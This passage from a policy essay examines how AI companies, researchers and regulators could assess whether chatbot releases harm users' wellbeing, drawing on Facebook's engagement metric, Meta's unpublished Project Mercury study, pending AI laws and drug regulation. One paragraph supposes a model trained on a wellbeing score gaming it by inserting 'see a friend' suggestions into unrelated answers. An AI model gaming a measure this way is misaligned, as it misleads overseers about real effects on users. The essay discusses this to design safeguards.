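5. the system does at least as well as feasible alternatives.

The second and third conditions are the most valuable, because they prevent a high total from hiding a serious harm. In the researchers' invented example, a firm introduces AI that raises output by 15 per cent and cuts errors by 12 per cent, but the firm's workers lose autonomy and meaning in their work. The firm would have to redesign the system before expanding it.

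The formula adds little. Costs are always positive, so RoF is positive whenever flourishing improves, however much the improvement costs. The ratio can also favour a small project over a far more beneficial one. An update that costs £1 million and adds 1,000 units of flourishing has twice the return of one that costs £100 million and adds 50,000. The researchers call for a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, but their expanded formula subtracts this year's flourishing from next year's, so it would count a drop caused by a recession as an effect of the chatbot.

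Read strictly, the first and fourth conditions would also block most updates, including good ones, because their effects on wellbeing are too small to measure. The evidence could not establish a positive return for the warmer chatbot in the worked example, or for most of its rivals. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has calibrated the weights or tested the framework in the field. A more practical rule for release decisions would replace the required positive return with a non-inferiority margin and keep the protections for particular outcomes and groups.

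*Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification* (Jenkins and Nericcio, 2023) describes the Human Impact Scorecard. An assessor identifies the setting in which people will use an AI system, chooses the human capabilities that matter there, and finds an established measure for each. The paper lists twelve capabilities, including bodily health, emotion, affiliation with other people, and play. Most come from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen, who judge a life by what a person is actually able to do and be.

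Jenkins and Nericcio insist that "the analysis is not the decision", and they leave the final weighing outside their project. A company could therefore fill in the scorecard perfectly and still not know whether to release its model. Jenkins and Nericcio also advise choosing cases that clearly belong to one setting, such as software that detects eye disease or predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, but a frontier chatbot is used in many settings. A company could complete a separate scorecard for each of the chatbot's main uses, such as homework, office work and companionship, and restrict the model only for the uses where a scorecard showed harm.

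## Who would run the assessment, and what would keep it honest

A company that assesses itself chooses the measures, runs the study and decides what to publish. Facebook, for example, adopted a measure in the name of wellbeing in 2018, and in 2020 it ran a wellbeing study that it did not publish.

### A wellbeing measure that rewarded arguments

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed, the stream of posts each user sees, would encourage people to interact with friends and family instead of passively watching videos. He cited research that this was better for wellbeing, and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used internal documents to show that the company also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that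 people might eventually stop using Facebook.

The company measured its success by "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment 30. The company then adjusted the points for how closely the people were connected. Before those adjustments, ten significant comments in a quarrel earned 300 points, three times as many as 100 likes for a wedding photo.

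Time on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, and the decline in comments slowed. But the company's researchers found that publishers and political parties had turned to outrage because it drew comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80 per cent. Many of the users Facebook surveyed in summer 2018 felt that their feeds had got worse.

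Staff proposed fixes, and in spring 2020 Facebook stopped boosting posts about politics and health based on how widely it expected people to reshare them. Early tests suggested that this reduced false content, and staff wanted to extend the change to other subjects. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," referring to the measure Facebook had introduced to improve wellbeing.

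Facebook replied that political divisions had been growing for decades before it existed, and that people will find ways to exploit any ranking system. The documents also don't show that users became lonelier or less happy, because staff were mostly studying posts and comments. So the episode is better evidence of how a measure can go wrong than of how Facebook affected people's wellbeing.

Training a model to do well on a measure can raise its score without improving what the measure is meant to track. Suppose a company rewards its model for suggesting that users see a friend. The model might start adding the suggestion to recipes and tax advice, and the score would rise even if nobody saw more of their friends. A company can guard against this by judging a release partly on something the model is never trained on, such as users' answers to an outside pollster. It can also let outsiders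 write some of the test conversations and keep them secret.

### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a deactivation experiment code-named Project Mercury. Outsiders know about it mainly from court filings by US school districts that are suing Meta and other social media companies. According to internal documents quoted in the filings, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison (Carrier Management, 2025). The company called off further work and did not publish the result.

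According to the filings, Meta internally blamed the finding on the "existing media narrative" about the company. One researcher disagreed, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee compared keeping quiet about it to the tobacco industry's conduct, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media’s Mental Health Impact*. Information for Practice's *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* reports that the school districts also allege Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

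Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that Mercury was only a pilot to find out whether researchers could overcome expectation effects, and that Meta stopped because they could not, according to LegalReader. His point is reasonable, since expectations can distort any deactivation experiment. The school districts' lawyers also chose which messages to quote. But Meta could have published the pilot with a warning about its flaws. The pilot's result pointed in the same direction as the deactivation experiment that Allcott and colleagues published that year.

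Meta took part in a better study that same autumn. It let outside academics run the experiment in which a further five weeks off Facebook or Instagram slightly improved people's emotional state. The academics took no money from Meta, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over what they wrote. Their result was also unflattering to the company, and they published it in 2025, more than four years after the experiment. That delay would make such a study useless for a decision about a single model.

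Companies may also have learned from Project Mercury that research is a legal risk. Its documents are now evidence against Meta, and a company that never asks its users about loneliness has no such documents to hand over in court. If assessment is voluntary, the companies that look for harm are the most likely to be penalized for it. Lawmakers could require every large developer to run the same study, or give some legal protection to companies that publish bad results promptly and act on them.

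### Three ways to divide the work

| | The company assesses itself | Independent researchers get data and access | A regulator requires evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the measures | The company | The researchers, within what the company can supply | The regulator |
| Who can suppress a bad result | The company | The company, if it can veto papers or end access | Nobody, if the law requires publication |
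| When results arrive | In days or weeks | Often after years | By a deadline, if the law sets one |
| Main weakness | Conflict of interest | Depends on the company's goodwill | Needs expert staff and is open to political pressure |

A company is well placed to assess its own models because only it can randomly assign millions of people to different versions, and its staff know what changed between them. OpenAI has also published unflattering results, including GPT-5.1's lower scores on emotional reliance. But publication is voluntary, so a company can stop. When OpenAI released its estimates of how many users show signs of distress, Platformer welcomed them in *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* and hoped for new figures within a year, but nobody outside OpenAI could require it to publish them.

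Independent researchers have less reason to hide a result, but a company can still limit what they study. Michael Wagner, a political communication scholar, observed Meta's 2020 collaboration with academics from the inside and described it in *Independence by permission* (2023). He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not think it should be a model for future work, partly because Meta's staff knew far more than the academics about what data existed and so had great influence over what the academics could ask.

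A regulator can insist on evidence, but it would need statisticians who understand trials and engineers who understand models. The most practical arrangement is probably for the company to assign the versions and pay for the study, an outside organisation to choose the questions and analyse the answers, and a regulator to receive the plan beforehand and the results by a fixed date. A company could adopt most of this now by publishing the plan itself.

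### Grants, data and privacy

The largest AI companies have begun to pay for outside research on wellbeing. In December 2025 OpenAI offered up to $2 million for work on AI and mental health. According to OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), the company received more than 1,000 applications, and a panel of its own researchers and experts chose the winners. Anthropic has since announced a $5 million programme that also offers grantees access to its models and technical support. Grantees are to work "fully independently" and publish their work for any developer to use.

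These grants will mostly improve behaviour tests. Anthropic is paying for evaluations of how models respond to users, and it sensibly asks for tests that penalise a model for being too cautious as well as for doing harm, and for graders checked against human experts. OpenAI wants datasets, rubrics and insights into how people express distress. But neither company says that its grants include access to user data, and without that access or large panels of their own, grantees can't find out whether people became lonelier with a new model.

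A study of that kind could also use up much of the money. The worked example in the previous section had 154,000 participants. Paying them $5 per survey for two surveys would cost $1.54 million, more than three-quarters of the budget for OpenAI's programme.

Companies have good reasons not to hand over conversations, in which people discuss their illnesses, marriages and employers. But a randomised comparison of two versions does not need conversations. It needs only the version each person had and that person's answers to a survey:

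1. The company invites a random sample of users, and those who agree receive a code number.
2. The company assigns each code number to the old or the new version and sends the list to an auditor.
3. An outside pollster asks the participants about loneliness and social contact, and records their answers under the code numbers.
4. The auditor joins the two lists, removes the code numbers and gives the data to the researchers.

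The pollster never shows the company an individual's answers and never sees what anyone typed. The company should have perhaps 30 days to check a draft for private information and factual errors, but no power to veto it.

The European Union's Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers a legal right to some data from very large online platforms and search engines. Lawmakers did not write it with chatbots in mind, although it may apply to a chatbot's search feature. The legal right also does not guarantee access. Platformer noted in October 2025 that the EU had accused Meta and TikTok of failing to give researchers the data they were entitled to.

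Where no such law applies, access depends mostly on the company. Partnership on AI's *Tech Industry Leaders Can Shape Responsible AI Beyond Model Deployment* praises Anthropic for publishing anonymised data on how people use Claude at work, but concludes that documenting a model's effects after release "is not yet an industry norm".

### What the law allows or requires

Governments can already delay some releases, but almost always because of severe risks.

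| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Could wellbeing evidence affect a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act in force, code voluntary | Yes, if the harm counts as a systemic risk |
| California's companion chatbot law | In force | Not directly |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Only if the audit standards cover it |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | More easily for a release than against it |
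| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Probably not |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Only if the government's standards cover it |

The EU AI Act offers the clearest route to running the assessment. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which can include foreseeable harm to public health or to society as a whole. These rules began to apply in August 2025, alongside a voluntary code of practice that helps developers show they comply (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*).

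Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, and the code lists public mental health as an example of where to look. If a signatory finds such a risk unacceptable, it should not release the model until it has reduced the risk. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

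A slight rise in loneliness might still not qualify as a systemic risk, because the Act defines such risks as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model can also be warm and flattering. The developer initially decides whether a possible harm counts. A large randomised study that found harm to teenagers' mental health would be difficult to leave out of that assessment, so publishing such studies could matter even without a new law.

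California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, which may include general assistants as well as companion apps. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not a person. From July 2027, they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. People harmed by a violation can sue.

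None of this requires an operator to show how its chatbot affects users before releasing it. The annual reports will also be hard to interpret, because more referrals could mean that users are in greater distress or that the chatbot now recognises distress better.

SB 53, California's law on frontier models, requires a report before release. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that the report must cover the model's capabilities, intended uses and catastrophic risks, and that violations carry fines of up to $1 million each. A developer could meet these requirements without surveying users.

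**The White House.** The federal government has influenced releases without a comprehensive AI law. After OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 preview at the government's request, the administration gave the company a "green light" for a broad launch in July 2026, according to the Center for American Progress. In June, the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models. Members of both parties asked for the legal authority and criteria behind the controls, according to the Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). If officials struggle to explain their criteria for national security, they would find it even harder to defend unpublished criteria for loneliness.

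In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Under it, each company is to hire an outside safety auditor by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). If those standards covered a company's own rules on wellbeing, an auditor could check whether the company had followed them, but only if it had set such rules.

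**Congress.** *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers only single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and that involve a weapon, an AI acting without meaningful oversight, or a loss of control. A series of suicides linked to a chatbot would not qualify, because each would be a separate incident. A proposal that Anthropic sent to lawmakers in October uses similar thresholds, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026).

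The July text also treats a catastrophic risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Evidence that a model makes people less lonely could therefore help justify a release, while evidence that it makes them lonelier would count only by reducing the expected benefits. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, which now sets no binding federal safety standards.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Its sponsor, Senator Adam Schiff, says it targets the "most dangerous" AI development, according to the news release carried by Targeted News Service, so approval would most likely depend on severe risks. Yet in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) bases his case for regulation partly on Congress's failure to regulate social media, whose harms were mostly of another kind.

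The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before use. From there, they could also check a wellbeing study, but only if the Commerce Department's safety standards included one. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the bill as protection for public safety, critical infrastructure and national security. It also calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling", so a state could add its own rules on wellbeing. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

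The bills are more useful as models for keeping auditors honest. Under FRONTIER's July text, a developer could not hire an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other. The organisations that judge the largest developers would need a licence, which they could lose if models they had approved proved unsafe. A government watchdog would report every year on whether the auditors remained independent of the industry, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Lawmakers could apply the same rules to whoever analyses a wellbeing study.

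### What drug regulation can teach

Drug regulators have long dealt with companies that test their own products. In the United States, the manufacturer runs the trials but must state in advance the main outcome it will measure and submit its data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose staff analyse them independently.

Erick Turner and colleagues showed why this matters in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008). They compared the FDA's files on 74 trials with what medical journals had published. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published all but one of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA's figure was 51 per cent. Project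 Mercury would have been harder to forget if a regulator had held a copy of its results.

Monitoring after approval matters too. A well-known example is the painkiller Vioxx, which went on sale in 1999. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial of about 2,600 people. Those taking Vioxx had 1.5 heart attacks, strokes or similar events per 100 patients per year, compared with 0.78 among those taking a placebo. An individual doctor could hardly have noticed the difference, because many older patients have heart attacks anyway. Loneliness is also common and has many causes, so user complaints would be a poor way to discover that a chatbot was adding to it.

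The comparison with drugs fails in several ways. A pill contains the same molecule for decades, but OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after 75 days. Regulators know which benefit to look for in a drug because it treats a stated condition, whereas people use chatbots for everything from algebra to grief. Patents help pay for drug trials by keeping copies off the market for years, but a rival can match a popular chatbot feature in weeks. Drug makers must also prove that their product works. Applying that rule to chatbots would block most updates, as would a strict reading of Return on Flourishing.

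Flu vaccines are a closer match. Manufacturers change the strains every year, and the FDA does not ask for a new trial of effectiveness each time, because it has already approved the way they make the vaccine. A regulator could similarly require a large study of a family of models, require another when a developer makes a major change such as adding long-term memory, and rely on monitoring in between. For most harms to wellbeing, the monitoring after approval is a better example to follow than the approval process.

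### Cost, delay and rivals

Such a study would cost little for a company with hundreds of millions of users but could ruin a start-up. Any legal duty to run one should therefore apply only to products above a threshold of perhaps 10 million monthly users. The study need not delay the release for most users, which weakens the objection about delay.

Competition is a more serious problem, because a company that publishes a bad result suffers for it alone. When OpenAI published its numbers of distressed users, Platformer called them "disturbingly large", and a rival that had published no numbers could not attract the same criticism. One remedy is a joint study in which one pollster asks users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same questions and publishes all the results on the same day. The companies should be able to agree on a questionnaire without breaching competition law, although an agreement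 to delay their products could breach it.

Ranking companies by their users' average loneliness would penalise those that attract lonely users, so the published figure should come from each company's own randomised comparison of its new and old model versions.

Open-weight models are harder to deal with. Prabhakar and colleagues report that by mid-2026, independent assessments placed the leading Chinese systems, many of which anyone can download, only about three to eight months behind the best closed American ones. A user who wants a chatbot that always agrees could soon run one at home, and no regulator could recall it.

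But most people use a chatbot through an app or website, which somebody runs even if the model behind it is free to download. If the duty to assess fell on whoever runs a large service, a company could not escape it by using another company's model. A few determined users would still get around any restriction, as they do with age limits. Competition is also less likely to undermine mild remedies. A company may lose customers if it withholds a model for six months, but few people would leave because it offered a less flattering setting.

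A lack of methods is a weaker excuse for not assessing wellbeing than for not assessing severe risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a proposed federal framework relies on severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits whose methods do not yet exist. Researchers have run randomised trials and measured loneliness for decades, but they lack access to the users and an agreed level of harm at which a company has to act.

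### Who decides what counts as wellbeing?

That level is partly a political choice, and so is the definition of the harm. One government might decide that a chatbot damages wellbeing by discussing contraception with teenagers, and the next might decide that it does so by refusing. An official who can block a product for making people's lives worse has much power over what the product may say. The dispute over export controls on Anthropic's models shows that companies may not learn which standard they have failed.

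This is a strong argument against giving a regulator a general power to block models on grounds of wellbeing, but a much weaker one against requiring evidence. People with very different views of a good life can usually agree that it is bad to be lonely against one's will, or to fail an exam after practising for it. A law could name a few such outcomes, require large developers to measure them and publish the results, and let adults decide what to do with the information. It could impose compulsory limits only to protect children or prevent severe harm, where agreement is wider.

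People would disagree about even a short list of outcomes. Some would be glad to talk to a chatbot every evening instead of their relatives, but this would count as a loss if assessors measured social connection by counting phone calls. Legislators should therefore choose the outcomes in public, review them every few years and hear from people who use chatbots for company, because a panel of clinicians and company staff could easily misjudge what those users want.
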